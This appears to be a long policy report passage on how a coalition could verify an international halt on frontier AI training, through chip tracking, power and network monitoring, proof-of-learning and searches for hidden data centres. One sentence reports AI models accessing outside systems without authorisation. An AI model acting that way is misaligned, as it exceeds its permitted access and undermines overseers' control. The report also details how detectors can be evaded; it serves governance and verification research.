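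Keeping a treaty is evidence of trustworthiness only if the state at some point stood to gain from breaking it. Decades of compliance with a ban on something the state never wanted are no evidence. Probably few past treaties gave states as much to gain from cheating as some leaders now see in winning an AI race. A clean record is therefore only limited reassurance, though a relevant breach is a serious warning. A state that openly withdrew from past agreements is also less worrying than one that secretly violated them, because it gave its partners time to respond.

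Records also go out of date when governments change, and policy can shift even under one leader. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), Trump in June ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release, then in September endorsed corporate "self-policing". A coalition should give more weight to conduct under the current leadership and to commitments that the next leader could not easily reverse.

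Ratification helps in judging whether a party can be trusted. Simmons and Hopkins point out that a government that ratifies a treaty has to win over people who want to constrain it as well as people who like the policy. An American president who got a halt through the Senate would have shown that support for it extended beyond the White House. China's leadership faces less opposition at home, so ratification there is probably weaker evidence. But Xi Jinping has led the country since 2012, so more of its record was made by the people who would be making the decision.

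Reputation is unlikely to restrain either country much. Downs and Jones expect powerful states to suffer least from breaking a promise, because other states have the most to lose by refusing to deal with them.

### Acts that a cheat would find too expensive

When promises are too easy to make to be convincing, a party can try to prove its intentions with a costly signal, an act that is worthwhile for an honest party but not for a cheat. The political scientist Andrew Kydd based his theory of how rivals come to trust each other on this idea. For the signal to work, an honest party must lose less by the act than it expects to gain from the halt, and a cheat must lose more than it would gain by being believed.

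An expensive gesture is weak evidence of honesty if a rich cheat would gladly pay for it too. Suppose a coalition thinks there is a 50% chance that a party is honest, and an honest party would make a certain gesture 90% of the time. If a cheat would make the gesture 80% of the time, seeing it raises the coalition's confidence in the party's honesty only to 53%. If a cheat would make it 10% of the time, confidence rises to 90%.

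A party can signal that it intends to comply by idling chips before a halt begins, but the signal is weaker when the coalition sets a lower limit on training compute. If the ban started at 10^24 FLOP, a party that owned 100,000 H100s could switch off 99% of them and still cheat, because at the training speeds assumed earlier, the remaining 1,000 could complete a banned run in about 23 days. If the ban started at 10^27 FLOP, the party would need all 100,000 chips for about 230 days, so idling 99% of them would end its plan to cheat.

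Early access to sites is a rather better way to tell honest parties from cheats. Any party that admits visitors risks losing commercial and military secrets, but a cheat also risks exposure. The test works only if visitors have some say in where they go, because otherwise a cheat can open every site except its hidden one at no extra risk. Refusing access is weaker evidence than granting it, because honest parties also have reasons to refuse. The Internet Governance Project notes that neither states nor businesses would be eager to show rivals their advanced hardware and software.

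### Anthropic's conditional promise

Anthropic has come closer than any other leading developer to promising a pause. In June 2026 it published *When AI builds itself*, an essay on how AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic wrote that if there were systems for verifying a slowdown, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

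Anthropic's statement is more a forecast of its own behaviour than a commitment. It depends on verification systems that do not yet exist and on rivals that have not agreed to anything. Anthropic adds that a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with rules on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Those requirements are sensible, but until someone meets them, the statement requires almost nothing of Anthropic and nobody can test it. The essay also contains smaller promises that outsiders can check, such as holding discussions with policymakers and other AI companies in the following months and publishing the results.

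Anthropic's record is mixed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, recalls that in February the company dropped the central commitment of its safety policy, a promise not to train any system unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone while competitors pressed ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone". The replacement policy commits Anthropic to transparency and to matching its rivals' safety efforts.

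Under Downs and Jones's rule, Anthropic's February reversal is relevant to a halt because competition is the source of pressure in both cases. The reversal suggests that the company might abandon a halt if it came to believe, rightly or wrongly, that a rival was cheating, so a coalition should want to know how much evidence of cheating Anthropic would require before it resumed training. The reversal does not show that Anthropic would break a halt that its rivals were keeping, because both the reversal and the June statement rest on the view that stopping alone achieves little.

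Nolan also reports that Anthropic had confidentially filed for a share listing a week before the essay came out, which led some observers to suspect that the essay was publicity. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but observes that he "is not worried enough to delay going public". Postponing the listing would have been a costly signal. Karpf adds that Amodei's proposals for regulation would all benefit Anthropic, because they would require rivals to adopt testing and auditing that it already does. If he is right, the company's support for such rules is weak evidence that it would accept a rule that hurt it.

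Anthropic's unilateral commitment to admit outside evaluators exposes the company to embarrassment and is better evidence than the conditional promise. However, Karpf doubts that evaluators would stay independent without government backing.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for four layers of control at each company: internal controls on its models, an internal team to check that these controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

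A former official of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which negotiates binding security agreements with companies, assessed the Accord in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. By law, CFIUS agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable, and enforceable. The Accord does poorly on all of these criteria.

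The accord would not halt training even if every signatory kept it perfectly, because it does not limit training. Its narrower aims include stopping models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways, which is a real problem. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that Anthropic had reported four cases of its models accessing outside systems without authorisation, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own. The disclosures count in the companies' favour, since they could have tried to keep quiet.

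Outsiders can verify only part of the Accord. They can find out whether a company has hired an auditor, but the auditor reports to the company's own board committee. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the Accord does not set up a common auditor or specify a testing method, so two companies could pass very different examinations.

Nobody can enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and spoke of self-policing. The former CFIUS official objects that the companies "believe" they "should" adopt the controls, which no one can hold them to, and that "will" appears only where they promise to meet regularly. This is slightly unfair, because the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) also includes the companies' statement that they "are committed to doing this". But the commitment has no date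 or penalty, so it would still be hard for others to prove that a company had broken it.

After a meeting with the Accord's signatories, the White House announced that the companies had agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the same day, which is a looser commitment. These deadlines are a useful test because anyone can see whether a company has met them. Missing one would be a bad sign in a company that wanted others to trust it with something harder, though meeting them would show little because hiring an auditor is cheap for companies of this size.

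Refusing to sign is also weak evidence of whether a party can be trusted. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among those who attended the White House meeting but did not sign. Yet Microsoft had already accepted something more demanding. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate their models before release, as Anthropic and OpenAI had done since 2024. A company that agrees to this risks officials finding something wrong with its model.

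### How companies kept an earlier set of promises

The Accord resembles eight voluntary commitments that the Biden administration obtained from 15 AI companies in 2023 and from Apple in 2024. One commitment, described in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), was to conduct internal and external security testing of systems before release. Others were to protect model weights and to report publicly on capabilities and risks.

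*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measures how well the companies kept their commitments. The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for documents each company had published by the end of 2024. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own documents showed it had met. Two of the researchers scored every case separately, agreed 76% of the time, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

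The average was just over half. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Amazon and Meta each scored 67%, Nvidia 50% and Apple 13%. The weakest area was the security of model weights, which matters for a halt because someone who steals a model does not have to train it. Eleven companies scored zero on this commitment and the average was 17%. (The paper also prints 22.9%, but its own company scores rule that out.)

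These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company could have excellent security but prefer not to describe it. Companies also got some points too easily. Those that made no audio or images automatically got full marks for watermarking them. Meta got credit for working with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

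The individual indicators are more informative than the totals. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which also helps them market the models, but only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator for sharing non-public information with the government. The companies did best where compliance was least burdensome, as Downs and colleagues would predict. The scores also show a selection effect, with the seven companies that signed first averaging 69% and the eight that signed two months later averaging 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better.

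The scores leave large gaps in the evidence needed to plan a halt. They do not cover xAI or any Chinese developer, and they end more than a year before Anthropic rewrote its safety policy. None of the commitments required a company to give up training a model, so even a perfect score would not show how the company would behave if it had to. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as fulfilment and require companies to report on it, for example after six months. These reports would at least give a coalition a useful record of whether companies kept their commitments.

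### Why US law may stop companies promising a joint pause

A company may also stay silent about a pause simply because its lawyers advised against promising one. Felstead (2026) explains the antitrust risk in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they condemn some agreements "per se", without considering any justification. Agreements among competitors to limit output are a standard example, and a joint pause would look very much like one.

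The legal risk depends on how companies arrange the pause. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) sets out the most detailed scheme, in which dangerous capabilities trigger the pause rather than a limit on FLOP. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models, and when a model fails, its developer stops work on it and on similar models. Other developers are told of the failure and pause their own similar work. The developer of the failed model investigates and adds safeguards, and work resumes only when the models meet a safety threshold. The paper describes four versions of the scheme, which differ in who makes the developers comply. The last column of the table gives Felstead's view of the legal risk.

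| Version | Who makes developers comply | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody, apart from public pressure | Low, because each company decides alone |
| Pausing agreement | The other developers, through contractual penalties | High, with a danger of automatic condemnation |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor with a separate contract with each developer | Lower than for a direct agreement, but still real |
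| Legal requirement | A regulator | Mostly gone |

Alaga and Schuett prefer the mutual auditor to an agreement among developers and hope that separate contracts with a third party would avoid the antitrust problem. Felstead is less confident, because one company's failed test would still shut down another company's work. He points out that commitments, notification, verification and penalties make a pause more likely to hold but also help a plaintiff prove that an unlawful agreement exists.

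Arguing that the pause is for safety might not protect companies from antitrust claims. A society of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks from AI. But a company's lawyers have to consider the risk of years of litigation, triple damages and class actions.

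The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could reduce the uncertainty by issuing guidance on when a safety pause would fall under the rule of reason. They have opened an inquiry into collaboration among competitors. Guidance would not fully solve the problem, since federal enforcement policy does not bind state attorneys general. An act of Congress requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds would work better, because developers would be obeying a law rather than conspiring. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. An exemption would be a middle course, and Alaga and Schuett note that other industries have received them for matters of public importance.

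A halt between states should largely avoid the problem if each government passes a law that binds its companies. The problem is greatest before those laws pass, when companies might want to slow down together. During that time, a coalition should not distrust a company for refusing to sign a joint pause. The coalition can instead look at what the company does alone, and at whether it lobbies for or against a law that would bind it and its rivals.

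## Check the chips and training runs a party declares

Once a party joins, the coalition can test its declaration of chips, sites and training runs, which is more definite evidence than promises. The declaration has to be correct, meaning that what it states is true, and complete, meaning that it leaves nothing out. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the job into four questions, each of which corresponds to a way of cheating:

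- Did the party really do the work it declared?
- Does the declared work comply with the rules?
- Have the declared chips also done undeclared work?
- Does the party have chips it has not declared?

The last question calls for a search, and chip records go only part of the way toward answering it.

### Register chips from the factory onward

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than relying on finding secret data centres. Only a few factories make the chips, whereas a party can hide a data centre or split one training run across many small ones.

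New chips would enter the register as they leave the factory. A census based on chipmakers' records and existing government registries would cover older ones. Aarne and Petrie expect the census to achieve high coverage fairly easily, because a small number of multinational companies hold most of the chips, though it could not rule out a secret government data centre. Aarne and Petrie also propose registering data centres, chip factories and the machines inside the factories. Inspectors would visit a random selection of each, for instance to confirm that a machine is still on its registered production line. Broken devices would go to a trusted facility for destruction, to stop a party from writing off working chips as scrap.

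Sales records are a weak substitute for this kind of tracking. In Tavenner (2026), *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explains that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. Each sale is an opportunity for smuggling. By one estimate, smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, despite American export controls. If those chips performed like H100s and one party controlled them all, it would have about twice as many as it needed to reach 10^27 FLOP in 100 days.

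### Confirm where the chips are

Inspectors can visit a site, count its chips, look for tampering, and leave seals and cameras behind. Feldgoise and his colleagues compared such physical inspections with mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and several ways for chips to report their location. Only physical inspections and "ping-based" checks met their standards for accuracy, security, verifiability and repeatability.

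In a ping-based check, trusted servers send the chip a signal and time its reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A cheating party can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer. The main weakness, according to Scher and Thiergart, is the private key, a secret number the chip uses to sign its replies. Anyone who extracts the key can have a different machine answer from the chip's declared location.

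The CSET team simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and in every one, pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections did. But the team was studying export controls, where the opponents are smugglers. A coalition would face governments with the money and laboratories to extract keys, so it should rely more on inspections than CSET's cost comparison suggests.

Location checks are coming into use. TRT World (2025) reported that Nvidia had developed an optional software update that estimates a chip's location from delays in its communication with Nvidia's servers. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud providers to use its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, which covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That is less than a quarter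 of the estimated number smuggled into China in two years.

American law does not yet require chip tracking. The Chip Security Act would require it, and The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill includes the act. In March the semiconductor industry's association called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. But Bill Foster, one of the act's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

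Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version of the bill a House committee passed in March would accept "periodic" audits. In a halt, a party that knows when the auditors are coming can move chips in or out beforehand, so visits have to be random or at very short notice.

A tracking system run by an American company is unlikely to satisfy China. The Chinese government summoned Nvidia in 2025 over an American proposal to put tracking functions in exported chips, as Taipei Times (2025) reported. A coalition would need software and servers that both sides had examined, and a way to track chips from makers other than Nvidia.

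### Find out what the chips are doing

Training and inference draw power in different patterns, which an outsider can measure without trusting the chip's software. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe to an Nvidia H200 chip. Their detector distinguished training from inference and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that weren't used to develop it.

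A detector built to recognize training may miss training in disguise. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, therefore fitted a detector only to permitted activities, an idle chip and a chip serving a model, and set it to flag anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When it ran continuously, it caught all 188 episodes of training inserted between inference work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

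The detector is vulnerable because it sets its alarm threshold from a sample of recorded permitted work. Kimpson found that adding 18 windows of training to 340 windows of permitted work let the best-hidden training run escape detection completely. The detector still caught ordinary training, so a test using only ordinary training would not have revealed the problem. Inspectors would have to witness the recording and test the detector with well-disguised training. The experiment used one chip and a very small model, and the simulated cheat did not adapt to the detector.

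One meter for a whole site would be much cheaper than a probe on every chip. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter that tracks this rhythm as it drifts. It detected at least 96% of undisguised runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate. An operator could blur the rhythm by greatly varying the amount of work in each cycle, which hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the meter still detected at least 87% of these disguised runs, and small-scale tests suggested that training this way takes 93% to 267% more computing.

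These results are encouraging for a ban on very large runs, but much less so for a strict ban that also covers smaller ones. The simulated run used most of the site's power. Even the honest version of the site included four small training runs that together used about 5% of the computers' peak power, so a run of that size would probably look normal. Reaching 10^24 FLOP in 100 days takes 230 H100s, which is about 2% of the chips at a site with 10,000.

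Inspectors can also watch the data that passes between chips. A network tap copies a sample of the traffic, and analysts compare it with the traffic the declared work should produce. Baker and colleagues note that tapping every link would mean redesigning advanced hardware, some of it packaged with the chips, and that analysts can't use encrypted traffic without the key. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that would record a cluster's traffic for later checking, but the device is so far only a schematic design.

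A simpler option is to restrict the traffic. Scher and Thiergart suggest connecting chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links can carry a chatbot's answers but not the much larger volumes of data that chips exchange during training, so the groups cannot efficiently combine for one big run. This requires physical access to the chips but no access to anyone's code. The group size has to match the limit on training, because 128 H100s running at half of peak speed can reach 10^24 FLOP alone in about six months.

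### Check that the claimed work is the real work

A party might declare a small training run when its chips were doing a larger one. To check, inspectors can repeat parts of the declared run, a method called proof-of-learning. The developer regularly saves the model's weights and records which data it used. The inspectors choose random stretches of the run, load the weights saved at the start of each, and repeat the training steps on computers they trust. If the declaration is correct, the resulting weights should roughly match the next ones the developer saved.

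They will arrive only roughly because fast AI hardware does not give exactly the same numbers every time. *OVIG* (2026) describes exact replay as difficult to deploy in optimised training, and mathematical proofs that would avoid replay as still too demanding for routine large runs. Its method compares gradients, the adjustments made to the weights during training, and tolerates small differences. Any tolerance leaves some room for forgery, though, and Baker and colleagues warn that a party may be able to fabricate results it never computed.

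Inspectors also need somewhere to repeat the work without exposing the party's secrets. Baker and colleagues propose a cluster in which the inspectors supply and secure the computers while the party controls what information leaves the building. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

Repeating the declared work cannot reveal whether the chips did anything else. For that, inspectors can use compute accounting, which means estimating how much computing the chips did in total, subtracting the work they have verified, and asking whether the remainder is large enough for a violation. A power meter seems an obvious way to estimate the total, but the energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, derive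 a limit on how much work could escape notice:

hidden operations ≤ [(r_high − r_low) × declared operations + E_spare] / r_hidden

Here r_high and r_low are the most and least energy that a declared operation could use, r_hidden is the least that a hidden one could use, and E_spare is the energy the operator can save on overheads such as cooling. Suppose a party declares 100 operations that could each use between 1 and 1.4 units of energy. Inspectors have to accept a total of 140 units as honest. A cheat could do the declared work with 100 units and use the other 40 for 80 hidden operations at half a unit each, if the chips have time for them.

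On Nvidia's older A100 chips, the worst-case limit on hidden computation was 1.16 times the machine's full capacity in the declared number format, so the meter alone ruled out almost nothing. The limit was this high partly because the assumptions were cautious, but an actual schedule designed to evade the meter hid at least 0.41 times that capacity. The limit fell to 0.059 times capacity when the researchers added the strongest restrictions, including letting the inspectors repeat the declared work under the observed conditions.

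Whether 0.059 is good enough depends on how much training compute the halt allows. If the figure also held for a site with 10,000 H100s, the unexplained capacity could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 20 days, but would need about 54 years to reach 10^27.

### Build the checks into the chip

A chip can also keep its own records. Secure boot makes it start only with approved software, and Confidential Computing lets it run an agreed program on secret data without revealing the data. With both, a chip could sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a model. Nvidia and other companies already sell chips with versions of these features, but Baker and colleagues expect determined attackers to defeat them. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after making a chip,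 and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Engineers could instead put a separate security processor beside the AI chip, inside a case that disables the chip if anyone opens it. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still classed it as needing research and development. Rivals would also have to trust whoever makes the processor. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could supply its own, with the device shutting down if the two disagree.

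A party could still try to slip compromised devices through the factory. Aarne and Petrie propose testing a random sample of finished devices, for example one in 1,000. Each compromised device then has a 0.999 chance of avoiding the test, and a batch of n devices has a 0.999^n chance of avoiding it entirely. The chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.999^n.

For a batch of 1,000, this is about 63%. (Their note mislabels the formula as the chance that none is sampled, but the 63% is correct.) The table covers other batch sizes.

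| Compromised devices | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 230 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 2,300 | 90% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

If each device controls one H100, a party would need 230 compromised devices to reach 10^24 FLOP in 100 days and 2,300 to reach 10^25. Testing one device in 1,000 is therefore reasonable for a ban at 10^25 FLOP but poor for one at 10^24. To have a 95% chance of catching a batch of 230, inspectors would have to test about one device in 77. These figures assume that the test never misses a compromised device. If it detects only half of them, a 63% chance of catching a batch falls to 39%.

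### Combine the methods and look for the weakest link

Baker and colleagues group the methods into six layers. Any one layer could in principle be enough to answer all four questions about a declaration, so using several provides backup if one fails.

| Layer | Evidence it provides | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | Basic versions on sale, but not secure against states |
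| Network taps | Traffic to compare with the declared work | Designs |
| Power and other physical sensors, plus repeated samples of work | Signs of undeclared computing | Single-chip experiments and simulations |
| Whistleblower programmes | Deliberate reports by staff | Could start soon |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent or revealing answers | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted messages and hacking | Already in use |

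The last three layers need little new technology, but their reliability is uncertain because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until research progresses substantially. The experiments and simulations published in 2026 are a start on that research, but none tested a real cluster whose operator was trying to cheat.

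Adding layers of verification helps only if they cover the weakest points. A rational cheat will choose the method least likely to be caught, so the whole regime's chance of detecting cheating is about the same as that of its least reliable check. Suppose inspectors would catch a false declaration 95% of the time, undeclared work on declared chips 90% of the time, and a hidden cluster 30% of the time. The cheat would build a hidden cluster, and the regime would catch it about 30% of the time. Raising the 90% to 99% would not change that, but a second, independent way of finding hidden clusters, also 30% reliable, would raise the chance of detection to 51%.

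This rule is only an approximation. The route that is easiest to hide may be too expensive, in which case a cheat would choose a riskier one. A cheat could also combine small violations, such as a few unexplained hours on declared chips and a modest hidden cluster. Baker and colleagues suggest leaving a buffer for this, for example by designing each check to detect violations half as large as the ones that matter.

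They are also optimistic about a full set of layers only for large-scale computing, which they define as thousands of advanced chips running for several months. That roughly matches a ban at 10^25 FLOP. Under a ban at 10^24 FLOP, inspectors would have to find much smaller violations, whose power use could fall within a power meter's margin of error.

### Use physical access where the technology is not ready

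Scher and Thiergart thought most of the methods they reviewed would need years of research, but argued that governments could act much sooner if they let inspectors in. Inspectors who cannot trust a chip's location signal can count the chips and leave cameras. If a power reading is hard to interpret, they can use temporary access to the code to learn what the permitted work looks like on that site's machines. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* sets out methods that a government could put in place in about a year.

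Physical access can replace some verification technologies better than others. An inspector can easily confirm that a chip is switched off and sealed, but cannot see what a running chip is computing. In the early years of a halt, the safest arrangement may be to keep many chips off and run only as many as inspectors can monitor. This would be expensive for the chips' owners, giving them a good reason to pay for better verification technology.

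### What a passed check proves

A party that passes these checks has shown that, during the period inspected, its declared chips were where it said they were and did roughly what it said they did. The strength of that evidence depends on the margin of error. If inspectors can account for 94% of a site's capacity, they have ruled out a violation that needs 10% of it but not one that needs 5%.

The result also covers only what the inspectors measured. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how a party might develop banned training methods on a small secret cluster and then use them in a larger run on monitored chips. The FLOP count of that run could still be accurate, so inspectors would have to examine the training method as well as the amount of computing to catch the violation.

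A pass is stronger evidence about how a party uses its declared chips than about its intentions. Suppose that a coalition thinks there is a 50% chance that a party is honest, and that honest parties pass 98% of the time. If every cheat used its declared chips and passed only 10% of the time, a pass would raise the coalition's confidence to about 91%. But if half of the cheats used hidden chips, those cheats would pass as often as honest parties, and a pass would raise confidence only to about 64%.

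## Search for chips and projects a party has not declared

A party can pass every check on its declared chips and still be training a model somewhere else. Checking that a declaration is correct is easier than checking that it is complete, because inspectors know where to go and what they should find. To check that it is complete, they have to look for something that may not exist, in places nobody has listed. If they find nothing, the party may be honest or the inspectors may have missed the site. A long record of correct declarations is therefore weak evidence that a party can be trusted, unless somebody has also searched hard for omissions.

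### Why hidden chips are the weak point

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for AI agreements and divide enforcement into three problems. A coalition has to prevent monitored chips from being used to break the rules, make sure every new chip goes to a monitored site, and find existing chips outside monitored sites. For each problem, they look for the "enforcement breaking point", the compute threshold below which a method stops working.

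Monitoring declared chips and tracking new ones both have a crude fallback that works at almost any threshold. If inspectors cannot tell what a site is doing, they can cut its power. If they lose track of new chips, governments can stop the few factories that make them. The search for hidden chips has no such fallback, because nobody can switch off a site they have not found. Lower thresholds make the search harder, since smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings and there are more such buildings to rule out. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips will fail first, although the proposals they reviewed concentrate on monitoring declared ones. They consider only technical feasibility, and a government's objections to foreign inspectors could stop a search well before technical limits do.

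If a coalition tracks every new chip, the hidden stock cannot grow after the halt begins, and the search only has to cover chips that went missing earlier. A party that plans to cheat therefore has a reason to divert chips before it signs. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has tried to estimate how many chips a party could divert under Plan A, its scenario for a deal between the United States and China. A reader's comment under the group's *Additional research for Plan A* (2026) quotes its estimate that a competent Chinese effort that began a year before the deal could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The post itself says the group is substantially uncertain about covert projects and that its members had different intuitions.

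### Count the chips that nobody can place

Koopmanschap and Barten start with figures from Epoch AI, a research group that uses company reports, analysts' estimates and news coverage to estimate who owns the world's AI chips. The total is 20.2 million frontier AI chips. These are probably H100-equivalents rather than individual chips, since Epoch AI puts 1 million H100-equivalents at about 5% of its total. Epoch traced 15.7 million to particular companies. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners.

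Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would trace many of those 4.5 million and leave about a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. If the AI Futures Project's percentages applied to the same total, a secret project would have 20,000 to 280,000 H100-equivalents, well below the limit but still a large number.

The figure of a million is a judgment and could easily be wrong in either direction. Most of the untraced chips probably belong to ordinary businesses. Epoch AI thinks the most important group is smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius, and the rest include government-backed projects, firms that buy their own chips, and scientific laboratories. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected an error as large as the figure itself, which had inflated the untraced category by about 1 million H100-equivalents. The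 stock is also growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that shipments of just one product line, the chips Broadcom helps make for Google, reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026.

A chip's location may be unknown even when its owner is known. Epoch had located sites holding only 15% of the total, though it was looking only for large ones. It told 404 Media (*Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*) that many data centres below 100 megawatts (MW) could add up to significant computing capacity. A coalition could do much better than Epoch because it could require owners to register their chips. It would then mainly have to search for chips whose owners were unknown or lying.

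Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 despite American export controls, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The figure combines an estimate of about 530,000, based on evidence of chips leaving legitimate supply chains (mostly indictments and investigative reporting), with one of about 700,000, based on evidence about the vendors who sell them inside China. The interval is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of the smuggling journalists and authorities detect. Epoch's 90% range for that share is 10% to 80%. The chips went to many buyers rather than to one hidden cluster, but the total suggests that a government could assemble a large cluster from chips its rivals had lost track of.

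Trade records can reveal some of these flows. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap is consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. This comparison was possible because Chinese customs recorded the imports. A government hiding chips from a halt might not publish such figures, so a coalition would also want records from companies and banks. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests requiring banks to flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware. Data centres need many specialised components besides chips, so Baker and colleagues recommend using information from the suppliers of those components.

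### Look for buildings, heat and power

If records do not show where the missing chips are, a coalition can look for the buildings that house them. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW, roughly what 10,000 H100-equivalents need. Almost all that power becomes heat, and the cooling equipment is visible from above.

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual for a building that small. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or hotel. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning and has no distinguishing features on the outside.

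The 10 MW figure rests on one open study, in which Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. The sample included no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the study doesn't show where in that range detection starts to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure comes from a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

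It could also be too optimistic. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, written by a trained imagery analyst, finds that ordinary satellite photographs are good for following construction at a known site but poor for finding data centres from scratch. Even very large ones can look too generic to identify. The disagreement is partly about method, because the analyst examined commercial images by eye. But searchers need to know how often a program mistakes other buildings for data centres, as well as how often it recognises real ones. Across a whole country, even a low error rate would produce many false matches.

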